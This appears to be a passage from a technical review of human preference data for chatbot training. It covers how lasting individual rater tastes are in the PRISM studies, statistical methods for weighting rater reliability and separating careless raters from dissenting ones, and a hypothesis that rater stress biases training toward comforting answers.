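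Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, built personal taste into a model of pairwise choices. In the larger of their two studies, 455 listeners heard two synthetic voices speak the same line and picked one. Half of them chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the agent they would rather talk to. The voices came from six commercial systems. In the model, each clip has a strength:

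strength = system + voice + clip + this listener's view of the system

The probability that a listener chooses a clip depends on the difference between the two clips' scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and on the listener's tendency to pick the agent that speaks first or second. If that tendency weren't modelled, a habit of choosing the first voice could be mistaken for a preference for the systems that happened to come first.

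The last term in the strength is a rater-by-item interaction, with systems as the items. A full session had 30 trials with two systems in each, so a listener heard each system about ten times, speaking different lines. This let the model estimate the interaction without any listener hearing the same pair twice. The model would still treat a listener's liking for one particular voice, or for how that voice spoke one line, as error.

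Girard and colleagues included the term so that listeners' individual tastes would not distort the comparison of systems. They do not report its size, which would indicate how much of the disagreement came from personal taste. In such a model, passing error has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.3. If listeners' views of each system had a standard deviation of 1, personal taste would contribute a variance of 2 to the difference between two systems. It would then account for about 2 / (2 + 3.3) = 38% of the disagreement on the model's underlying scale. This would only establish that the tastes held for a session of about 20 minutes.

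## What stays the same in a person across different conversations

A person may make the same choice every time they see a particular pair of answers, or they may show the same leaning, such as a preference for short answers, across new pairs. Retests measure the first kind of consistency, but personalisation depends on the second, because a chatbot rarely chooses between answers the user has already judged.

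### Repeated choices and general leanings

A rater can be consistent when shown the same pair again without being consistent across different pairs, and vice versa. For example, a rater who picks the shorter answer 65% of the time, whatever the pair, will make the same choice on a repeated pair 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), little better than a coin toss. But over 100 different pairs, that rater will pick the shorter answer about 65 times, and a fair coin would land heads that often in 100 tosses less than once in 500 tries.

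A second rater always makes the same choice when shown the same pair again, but their reasons are specific to each pair, such as a recipe that contains coriander, a poem that mentions their home town, or a travel plan that includes a museum they disliked. They pick the shorter answer half the time, so a developer who knew all their past choices would still not know how long the next answer should be.

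The rater-by-item interaction includes both a rater's taste for features found in many items, such as length, and taste specific to a single item. For example, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't show whether the repeated choices had anything in common.

By contrast, the PRISM dataset contains several conversations from most participants but few exact repeats. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on preferences that change over time, describes PRISM as the only public dataset in which the same person scores several models' answers to one prompt and also completes a survey of their preferences.

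However, differences between people's average ratings in PRISM are not good evidence of lasting taste. *PEARL* reports that participants' average ratings of a given model had a standard deviation of more than 13 points, even for the model they agreed on most, and concludes that the same output gets widely different evaluations. But participants wrote their own prompts, so they were rarely judging the same output. Each participant also rated only about 21 opening answers from 21 models, so their average for a given model usually rests on one or two ratings. That average reflects the prompt, the participant's leniency and momentary error as well as their taste.

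### Personal weights for length and other features

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for preferences that carry over from one conversation to the next. They analysed 29,347 opening answers rated by 1,396 PRISM participants, with a median of six conversations per person and about 3.7 answers per conversation. For each answer, they measured 12 text features, including length, use of lists and headings, relevance to the prompt and phrases typical of a refusal. They compared answers only within a conversation, so a generous rater or an easy prompt could not distort the results.

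Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average on the 100-point scale, with the other features held constant. Those with one standard deviation more refusal phrases scored 2.14 points lower.

These weights describe the whole group. To see how individuals differ, Chen and colleagues fitted a model for each feature in which

weight in one conversation = shared weight + person's departure + conversation's departure

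A person's departure from the shared weight stays the same across their conversations, while each conversation adds a new departure of its own. Suppose the shared weight on length is 5.5 points, and someone who likes brevity has a personal departure of −4. When they ask for a detailed packing list, the conversation might add 3, which makes the weight 4.5 that time. The model estimates how widely each kind of departure varies, which doesn't require an exact value for each one.

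| Feature | Variation between people | Variation between a person's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Refusal phrases | 0.121 | 0.131 |
| Coherence | 0.100 | 0.162 |
| Density of names and numbers | 0.085 | 0.124 |
| Lists and headings | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.002 | 0.156 |

These are standard deviations on a scale that adjusts for how widely each participant spreads their ratings. The shared weight on length is 0.23 on this scale. If personal weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven has a negative weight and so prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

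After a correction for testing all 12 features, the differences between people were statistically significant for the first five in the table. By contrast, how much relevance mattered varied from one conversation to another but hardly at all between people.

Some of the variation between conversations is systematic. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it was also higher after long prompts. A person may consistently want one line about a train time and three paragraphs about a divorce, but a single personal weight for length can't describe that preference.

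Chen and colleagues used simulations to check whether chance could have produced the differences between people. In 100 simulated datasets where everyone gave length the same lasting weight, the test statistic never rose above 5.7, compared with 103 in the real data. In another 50 datasets, they set the variation between people to 0.171, and the test detected it every time, with an average estimate of 0.172. The result was not mainly due to some people habitually writing long prompts, since adjusting for prompt length and conversation type lowered the estimate from the real data only to 0.165.

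The size of the differences is less certain. The main model estimates that the personal weights on length have a variance of 19.3 on the original rating scale (a standard deviation of 4.39 points). A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, estimates a variance of only 5.9, with a 95% interval from −10.2 to 19.9. The interval includes zero, and 19.3 is close to its upper end. People probably do differ in how much they value length, but perhaps by less than the figures in the table.

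Participants' written comments provide separate evidence that a person's preference about answer length lasts across conversations. After each conversation, participants could say what they would have changed, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. In the fitted model, asking for shorter answers in half of one's other conversations is associated with a weight about 3 points lower than never commenting on length. The difference was about 1.75 points when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Comments on the same conversation had no detectable link with its ratings, perhaps because participants wrote them after the whole exchange and were reacting to later answers.

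### Why real differences can be hard to recover

A study can establish that people differ without being able to tell how any one of them differs. Suppose people's lasting weights on some feature have a variance of 1. The weight measured in a single conversation departs from the person's lasting weight with a variance of 9. Averaging over n conversations divides the 9 by n, so the reliability of a person's average is

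reliability = 1 / (1 + 9/n)

With six conversations, this is 1 / (1 + 9/6) = 0.40. Lasting differences account for 40% of the variation between people's averages, and the rest comes from which six conversations they happened to have. If someone's average is 2 points above the group's average, the best guess is that their lasting weight is 0.8 points above the group's average.

| Conversations per person | Reliability |
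|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.57 |
| 36 | 0.80 |
| 81 | 0.90 |

With 1,400 participants, though, six conversations each would be more than enough to show that the differences exist. If a researcher split each person's conversations into two sets of three, the averages from the two sets would correlate at 0.25. Without lasting differences, the correlation would nearly always fall within 0.05 of zero.

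Chen and colleagues tried this kind of split on PRISM and found almost no correlation between the halves (0.018 for length and 0.021 on average across the 12 features). They then simulated the same procedure with known differences between people. When the variation in personal weights matched their estimates, the correlation for length was 0.044. With twice that variation, it was 0.133. The observed 0.018 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so it is compatible with differences of the estimated size or with none, but differences twice as large look unlikely.

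The correlation must be low mainly because each weight is estimated from three or four ratings. These are weak evidence of how length affects a person's ratings if the answers differ in many other ways or are all about equally long. Changes between conversations can't be the main reason, because the weight on length varies no more between conversations than between people. If the researchers could measure the weight in each conversation exactly, two halves of three conversations each would correlate at 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

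Under the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.044 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.08 for a person's full history. Reaching a reliability of 0.50 with this method would take roughly 60 conversations per person. Collecting more answers per conversation would also help, as would relying more on conversations where the answers differ greatly in length.

### What personal information adds to predictions

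Chen and colleagues next tested whether information about a person helps a model predict their ratings in a conversation it has not seen. They counted how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as the participant. A shared model with no information about the individual matched the participant's order for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows the change in percentage points when they added information about the person or used a better shared model.

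| Change to the model | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the person's other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's liking for particular AI models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
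| Better shared model, no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The most useful personal information added 0.13 points, about an eighth of the gain from a better shared model. Even that gain could be chance, because the researchers made 12 comparisons and didn't adjust the intervals for that number. Comments may have helped so little because few people made relevant ones. The researchers' rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%, but missed roughly four fifths of the requests that a human coder would have identified.

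It would be a mistake to infer from the 0.13 that people hardly differ, because even perfect knowledge of their leanings might not add much. If predictions and ratings both follow bell curves and have a correlation r within conversations, the share of pairs in the right order is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An accuracy of 65.8% corresponds to r = 0.476, so the shared model explains r² = 22.7% of the variance in ratings within a conversation. Personal weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.171, so they account for another 0.171² = 2.9%. Knowing everyone's weight on length exactly would raise r² to 25.6% and accuracy to 66.9%, a gain of about 1.1 points. If the smaller estimate from the second method is right, the gain would be about 0.3 points. Knowing the personal weights for all five significant features might add 2.4 points, if the main estimates are correct and the features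 vary independently.

Knowing each person's taste for length perfectly would thus improve predictions at most about as much as using the better shared model. Most of that gain disappears when the estimate of each person's weight on length is unreliable. However, the calculation covers only the 12 measured features, and people may differ more in their taste for humour, political framing or warmth, which those features don't capture well.

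Personal feature weights reduced the error in predicting ratings by 2.1 squared points but didn't improve the predicted order of answers. Predictions didn't clearly improve as the number of earlier conversations rose from one to five or more, though the intervals were too wide to rule out an improvement. With at least five earlier conversations, knowing which AI models a person had liked changed accuracy by 0.32 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.79.

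### The same participants two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on PRISM participants themselves. In September 2025, about 22 months after the original study, 530 of them from 52 countries returned to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. All four used Llama models from Meta:

- an ordinary model with no further training
- a pooled model, trained further on all PRISM participants' ratings together
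- a personal model, trained on the same ratings but told who had given each one
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the participant

The personal model learned a short numerical code for each participant and used it whenever that person returned. Participants held four conversations with each chatbot. They first picked the best of four opening answers to the same prompt, then talked to all four chatbots side by side, and finally ranked and rated them.

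Participants picked the personal model's opening answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, compared with 25% by chance. The difference was borderline statistically significant. After the full conversations, they ranked the personal model above the pooled one 51% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 53%. On the 100-point scale, they rated the personal model 5.78 points above the ordinary model and the pooled model 4.33 points above it. So about three quarters of the improvement came from training that ignored who gave which rating.

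The remaining 1.46 points may overstate what personal tuning added. Technical faults interrupted some conversations, most often with the pooled model, and the main analysis adjusts for them statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped the interrupted conversations, the gap between the two models fell to 0.90 points. It was 0.68 when they dropped every trial with a fault, and 0.41 when they dropped every participant who had experienced one.

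The study also measured how consistent participants were with themselves, as a standard for language models that imitated them. The researchers converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given directly. The two rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Their average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.57, so if there were no ties, they put about 79% of pairs in the same order.

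For this baseline, participants ranked and rated the same conversations in the same trial, one task straight after the other, so it does not measure stability over two years. Nearly a third of the time, their favourite depended on whether they ranked or rated the chatbots, which shows that preferences between similar chatbots can be weak. Some of these differences may come from equal ratings rather than a change of favourite.

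Participants' descriptions of what they wanted from AI seem to have changed much less. At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues showed each person the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written in 2023. Of the 530 participants, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences. They could also edit it, and 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average. When the researchers sorted the instructions into 20 themes, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. Over the same period, the share who used AI language models daily grew from 5.3% to 32.3%.

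The 92% probably overstates how stable these preferences are. People saw their old instructions before judging them, and agreeing took less effort than rewriting. Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected, which suggests that people readily accept a view presented as their own. A better test would have asked people to write new instructions before showing them the old ones. Also, few people would disown a wish for honest and polite answers, and that wish doesn't determine which of two such answers they would choose.

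### Why tuning to each person gained so little

Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from the same participants' other conversations in the original study, and personal information added almost nothing, even though tastes had little time to change. Some tastes may well have changed by 2025, which could explain why ratings from 2023 were of little use then, but it can't explain the similar result within the original study.

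A shortage of data per person is a more convincing explanation. *EXACT* (2026), which proposes a way to personalise a model's answers, tests reward models that are each trained on one person's comparisons. For ten PRISM participants with about 20 comparisons each, these models predicted between 50% and 59% of choices correctly, depending on the underlying language model. Ten people is a small sample, but a model with too few examples to learn from would be expected to score near 50%.

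The methods may also have been too weak. The personal model in *PRISM-X* built each participant's code from only ten shared components, which may suit common tastes better than unusual ones. Newer methods appear to do better. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65–68% accuracy on a subset of PRISM for a reward model that works out scoring criteria for each user, compared with about 63% for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model.

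That gain of two to five points is much larger than 0.13, but the subset favours personalisation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs of answers on which five automatic judges strongly disagreed. A reward model that reasons about criteria may also be more accurate for everybody, as the better shared model was in the study by Chen and colleagues. To isolate the value of personal information, one would have to give the same model another user's history and measure how far its accuracy fell.

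The remaining explanation is that people differ only slightly, and the estimates for length suggest that this is part of the reason. If the largest measured leaning explains at most about 3% of the variance in ratings within a conversation, a model that learns it perfectly will still make mostly the same predictions as one that doesn't. Both studies also asked the chatbots for answers of about 50 words, which left less room for tastes in length or layout to matter.

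But a personal model may beat a pooled model only narrowly even when people's tastes differ. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences may ask about different things. If those who ask about philosophy tend to like long answers, the pooled model can learn to answer philosophical questions at length without any information about who is asking. The personal model's lead would then leave out that part of their taste.

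Small gains from general leanings also do not rule out lasting tastes for particular answers. A participant might prefer the same reply about their home town two years later, for reasons that no measured feature captures. The returning participants could have settled this by rating some answers from their 2023 conversations again, but they rated only answers from new conversations.

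## Telling careless raters from raters with unusual tastes

A developer can adapt a chatbot to someone's tastes only if that person's choices reflect them. A rater who often disagrees with everyone else may have unusual tastes, or may not be reading the answers. The best-known statistical methods for judging raters measure how often each one agrees with the others, so they tend to treat both kinds of rater alike.

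### Estimating reliability from agreement

Dawid and Skene introduced the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It assumes that every item has one unknown true answer and that each rater has their own error rates. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) describes a simple version in which each rater has a single probability of giving the true answer. The full version gives each rater a separate probability for every combination of true and recorded answer.

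The method estimates the answers and the error rates together, in a loop that *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) sets out in general form. For pairwise choices and one r per rater, it runs as follows:

1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as a first guess at the true answer.
2. Estimate each rater's r as the share of their choices that match the guesses.
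3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be the true one, giving more weight to raters with a higher r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting matches in proportion to those probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 amounts to a weighted vote. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) gives the weight, which for two options is log(r / (1 − r)).

| r | Weight of the rater's vote |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
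| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 |

Suppose a rater with r = 0.9 chooses A and two raters with r = 0.6 choose B. The majority favours B, but A has a total weight of 2.20 and B has 0.81, so A has an 80% chance of being the true answer. Weighting is most useful when careless raters are common. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case in which they outnumber the careful ones. Majority voting does badly there, but the Dawid-Skene method still identifies the careful raters. The weights can be too extreme, though. A rater whose first five choices all match the guesses has an estimated r of 1 and therefore an infinite weight.

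### What happens to a careful dissenter

It is reasonable to assume one true answer when raters decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. In matters of taste, the method treats whatever most raters prefer as the truth. A careful rater who likes short answers when most people like long ones might match the majority on only 30% of pairs. The method would give this rater a weight of −0.85 and, because the weight is negative, count their vote for B as evidence for A.

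Suppose three raters with r = 0.8 judge a pair, and two choose A and one chooses B. The model gives A an 80% chance of being the true answer. If the dissenter votes fourth and also chooses B, the raters are evenly split, but A's chance rises to 90%. The model counts the dissenter's vote against the answer they chose, whereas a random clicker's vote would have left A's chance at 80%.

A milder dissenter might agree with the majority on half the pairs and disagree on the other half, giving r = 0.5, the same as the random clicker. If both judged the same pairs again, the dissenter would repeat nearly every choice and the clicker about half of them, but the method doesn't use repeated judgments.

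Some people have ordinary tastes in recipes and unusual ones in poems. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* gives a similar example with two types of item. In that example, the Dawid-Skene method does worse than a majority vote because it gives most weight to raters who are good at only one type.

### Filters tested on known spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether filters based on rating behaviour remove the right people. This requires data that still include raters the original researchers identified as spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged the same 350 items for safety. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork.

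The researchers scored each rater separately by average kappa with the other raters and by two established methods, MACE and CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest scorers. A filter classifies raters better than keeping everyone only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the crowdwork survey, no filter met this standard at any cutoff. On the safety data, kappa and MACE met it when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and worked best at 2–4%.

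The filters did poorly partly because they are better at catching erratic raters than uniform ones. Most spammers looked like ordinary raters, and those who stood out gave unusually uniform answers. Someone who always answers "no" can agree with a group that mostly answers "no" better than a thoughtful dissenter does. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters. The test depends on the original researchers' quality checks, which may have missed some spammers and wrongly flagged some careful people.

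### Letting groups have different true answers

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that a rater either gives the true answer or ignores the item and answers from a personal habit, such as usually clicking "no". Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep this idea but give each group of raters its own true answer to each item. In their model, a rater with competence θ

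- gives their own group's true answer with probability θ
- answers from a personal habit with probability 1 − θ

The program estimates each group's answers and each rater's competence together. If most members of a small group choose B where everyone else chooses A, the program can record a real difference between the groups instead of marking the small group as incompetent.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 500 items with two possible labels and 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Across simulations, the groups held opposite views on anywhere from none to all of the items. Each item received five ratings. When the groups often disagreed, older methods recovered the majority's views but increasingly missed the minority's, whereas NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of raters' competence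 correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the average rate of careless answers rose from 0 to 25%, accuracy on the minority's views fell by about 4% on average. NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they disagreed very often.

Small groups need much more data. When the minority was 45 of 150 raters, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's views. When it was only 15 raters, even 15 ratings per item didn't reach that accuracy. With five ratings per item, a group that makes up 10% of the raters has no raters on about 59% of items.

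These simulations suit the model well, since everyone in a group holds the same view and careless raters answer at random. Real groups fit those assumptions less closely. The researchers also used ratings of how polite and how offensive texts were, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. They trained language models on NUTMEG's labels, on a single label per text, or on all the raw ratings, and compared the predictions with ratings from new people. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another, and Ivey and colleagues suggest that views of offensiveness didn't vary systematically between these groups.

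NUTMEG doesn't help with a rater whose unusual tastes aren't shared by a known group. If a 40-year-old woman dislikes bullet points and the other women in the data like them, the model counts her choices as errors, just as the older methods would. Developers could instead form groups from rating behaviour, which Ivey and colleagues mention but did not test. But ten people who always click "no" would then form a very consistent group. Making every rater a group of one doesn't work either, because any set of choices could then come from a perfectly competent rater with unusual views.

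### Separating taste from a habit of clicking left

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, model one kind of carelessness directly. When a rater compares item i on the left with item j on the right, the model predicts

choice = (θᵢ + δᵢ) − (θⱼ + δⱼ) + γ + error

A positive result means the rater prefers i. θ is an item's score in the shared ranking, δ is this rater's departure from that score, and γ is the rater's tendency to click left. If the form randomly assigns the items to left and right, unusual taste can't produce a large γ, because the rater's favourite appears on each side about half the time.

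In one dataset, 94 volunteers judged which of two faces looked older. One volunteer clicked left 191 times out of 200, and another clicked left all 63 times. In a second dataset, observers compared versions of an image for quality. For one image, seven of the ten observers with the strongest position bias never clicked right. Xu and colleagues traced this to the website, which selected the left button by default.

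Adding δ and γ reduced the error in predicting new choices by 22% for the faces, 37% for that image, and 12% for a third dataset, in which people said which of two universities they would rather attend. These gains reflect both taste and clicking habits, so we can't tell from them how large either effect is.

The model also sometimes mistakes careless raters for raters with unusual tastes. Of the first ten observers it gave a personal ranking of the images, nine always clicked the same side. Their choices imply that every image is about equally good, which is a large departure from the shared ranking. A researcher could catch this by checking the personal scores, θ + δ, which are close to zero for someone who clicks without looking, while someone with unusual tastes has large scores in a different order from the shared ranking.

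Xu and colleagues assume that most people share a ranking and only a few depart from it. In the university data, the model gave only 7 of 340 people a distinct ranking, partly because people made just 26 comparisons each on average. Xu and colleagues call a volunteer who ranked faces by age in nearly reverse order "adversarial" and would remove them. That makes sense for ages, which have right answers, but someone who ranks universities in reverse order may want a small one near home.

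### Reliability weights in chatbot training

Two recent methods use reliability estimates when training chatbots on MultiPref, whose 227 raters have individual identifiers. Both can be added to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the rater's record with the chatbot's own current preferences. Let p be the probability that the chatbot assigns to the rater's choice, and η the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the choice is correct is then

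w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

A rater's reliability is the average w of their choices. If η = 0.9 and the chatbot gives a choice a probability of p = 0.2, then w = 0.69, and training still mostly follows the recorded choice. If p = 0.05, w falls to 0.32, and training gives more weight to the rejected answer (0.68) than to the chosen one (0.32).

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, run the full Dawid-Skene loop, where the true answer can be A, B or a tie. They drop the pairs inferred to be ties and give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree.

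Both teams tested their chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each chatbot's answers with a reference model's. The table shows how often each chatbot won, adjusted for answer length.

| Study and base model | DPO alone | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
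| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

These gains don't show that the discounted choices were careless. A single automatic judge scores the answers in the benchmark, so a method could do better by removing either random clicks or minority tastes. Cao and colleagues show some choices that do look like mistakes, including one for an answer that ran on into unrelated problems when the prompt asked for a single number. But that example comes from a different dataset, which has no rater identities.

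Cao and colleagues also tested their reliability estimates by adding known amounts of random error to copies of a dataset, and the estimates followed the true reliability closely. But they treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, so the test included no raters with legitimate but different tastes. Their proof that the method finds the true reliability likewise assumes that each pair has one correct preference, and that a chatbot already predicts it perfectly.

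Huang and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.646 on MultiPref, on a scale where random answers would score about 0.33. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Those below 0.4 had mostly judged too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a low score was often not a sign of carelessness. The share of tied pairs rose from 12% when every vote counted equally to 29% when they did not. The extra ties probably include close calls, but a pair on which two groups have firm, opposite preferences could also come out as a tie and then disappear from training.

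HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each judgment's position in the record as if it were a rater. Training still improved on most measures, but the scores for these positions can't be used to judge how reliable any individual is.

### Comparing raters with themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking raters against their own earlier choices. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The usual check compares the rater with an expert, and the two agree with probability

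1/2 + cη/2

where c measures how far their tastes align, from −1 to 1. If c is −0.4, a rater who always pays attention agrees with the expert 30% of the time, and one who never does agrees 50% of the time. For a rater with opposing tastes, taking more care lowers the score.

Expert checks also require many choices per rater. Liu and colleagues calculated how many choices it would take to tell attentive raters from less attentive ones, even for an ideal checker who knew how the whole population would split on each pair. For three of four preference datasets, the checker would need roughly 100 to 500 choices per rater, because most pairs were close calls.

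When the same rater judges a pair twice, the two choices agree with probability

1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

where δ is the chance that an attentive rater has no firm preference and guesses. No one else's taste enters the formula, so a consistent dissenter scores as well as anyone.

But repeated comparisons let us estimate only the product (1 − δ)η. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, which is doubtful for AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice on 68% of repeated pairs, which makes the product 0.36. They could have paid attention to 36% of the pairs and had firm preferences on all of those, or paid attention to every pair and had firm preferences on 36%.

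### Attention checks and response times

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it should get right, so near-ties can't explain a failure. Researchers often use these checks alongside other exclusion rules. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) for failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. That total doesn't show how many raters were careless, since a technical fault could also leave a pair incomplete.

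Passing an attention check doesn't prove that a rater kept paying attention. Attentive raters can also be inconsistent, as participants in the kidney allocation study were on hard cases.

Response times cover the whole session, but they are harder to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and scored them on six qualities. The raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. To read both stories in full in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read about 560 words a minute and would have no time left for scoring.

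The researchers kept an unusually fast rater because the rater was an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady, and because removing the rater changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. These reasons are sensible but not conclusive, since someone can skim at a steady pace and one rater's random choices might not move an average much. Showing the rater a few pairs twice would have been a better test. A slow choice doesn't prove care either, since people in the kidney study took longer when they departed from their usual choice.

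### Drift with time on task

If tiredness makes raters careless, their ratings should change as they work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two raters and weak for the third. Runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch, when agreement between the raters was falling fastest.

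This fits people labelling without paying attention, but a change in the texts could produce similar numbers. If labels come in random order, the average run length is 1 / (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of each label. With three equally common labels, the average is 1.5. If one label made up 60% and the others 20% each, the average would be 1.8, even if raters paid full attention. Raters may also have learned to use the labels differently, as happened in the study of influence techniques.

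Few studies have measured fatigue in people who rate AI answers. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when raters made a plain choice between two answers, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 when they used sliders for how much they supported and opposed each answer. Each method had only five raters, so the differences between methods could come from the raters instead. Du doesn't define the quality measure. If it uses the same 0–1 scale as the paper's agreement figures, the decline seems very steep.

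Du also had raters repeat 10% of the examples after a week. With plain choices, self-agreement was 0.73, while agreement between raters averaged 0.67 across three datasets. If both figures are simple percentages, lasting differences between raters account for 6 of the 33 points of disagreement, or 18%. That is close to the figures for labelled texts, but it is weak evidence because the groups were small and the measures were not defined.

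### When many raters shift together

All the reliability models in this section treat carelessness as varying from person to person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead consider strain that affects many raters in the same way. They hypothesize a "rater state shift", in which people who work for long periods under stress, perhaps after reading about violence or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval.

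Suppose calm raters split evenly between a comforting answer and a practical one, and stress raises the chance of choosing the comforting one by 15 percentage points. If 20% of judgments come from stressed raters, the overall share choosing the comforting answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 50% to 53%. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would make the 53% estimate more precise, not bring it back to 50%.

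Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If raters are in clusters of n and answers within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers.

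A reward model that learned the 53% exactly would score the comforting answer log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 higher than the alternative. Training the chatbot on that reward could enlarge the effect. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With λ = 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

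If stress affected most raters, reliability models could make the problem worse, because the shifted preference would become the majority's choice and the few unaffected raters would look unreliable. Retesting the same people under the same stress wouldn't expose the shift, because they would repeat their choices and appear to have a lasting taste.

There is no direct evidence yet that any of this happens. Research on the strain of such work comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also acknowledge that a chatbot's warm tone may be a deliberate design choice. They predict that raters like unconditional approval more as they see more disturbing material, and that the resulting chatbots are especially comforting when users are distressed but not when they ask neutral questions. Outsiders can test the prediction about chatbots, though other causes could produce the same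 pattern. Testing the prediction about raters requires records of what each person had read and chosen over time, and only the companies that collect the data have those records.
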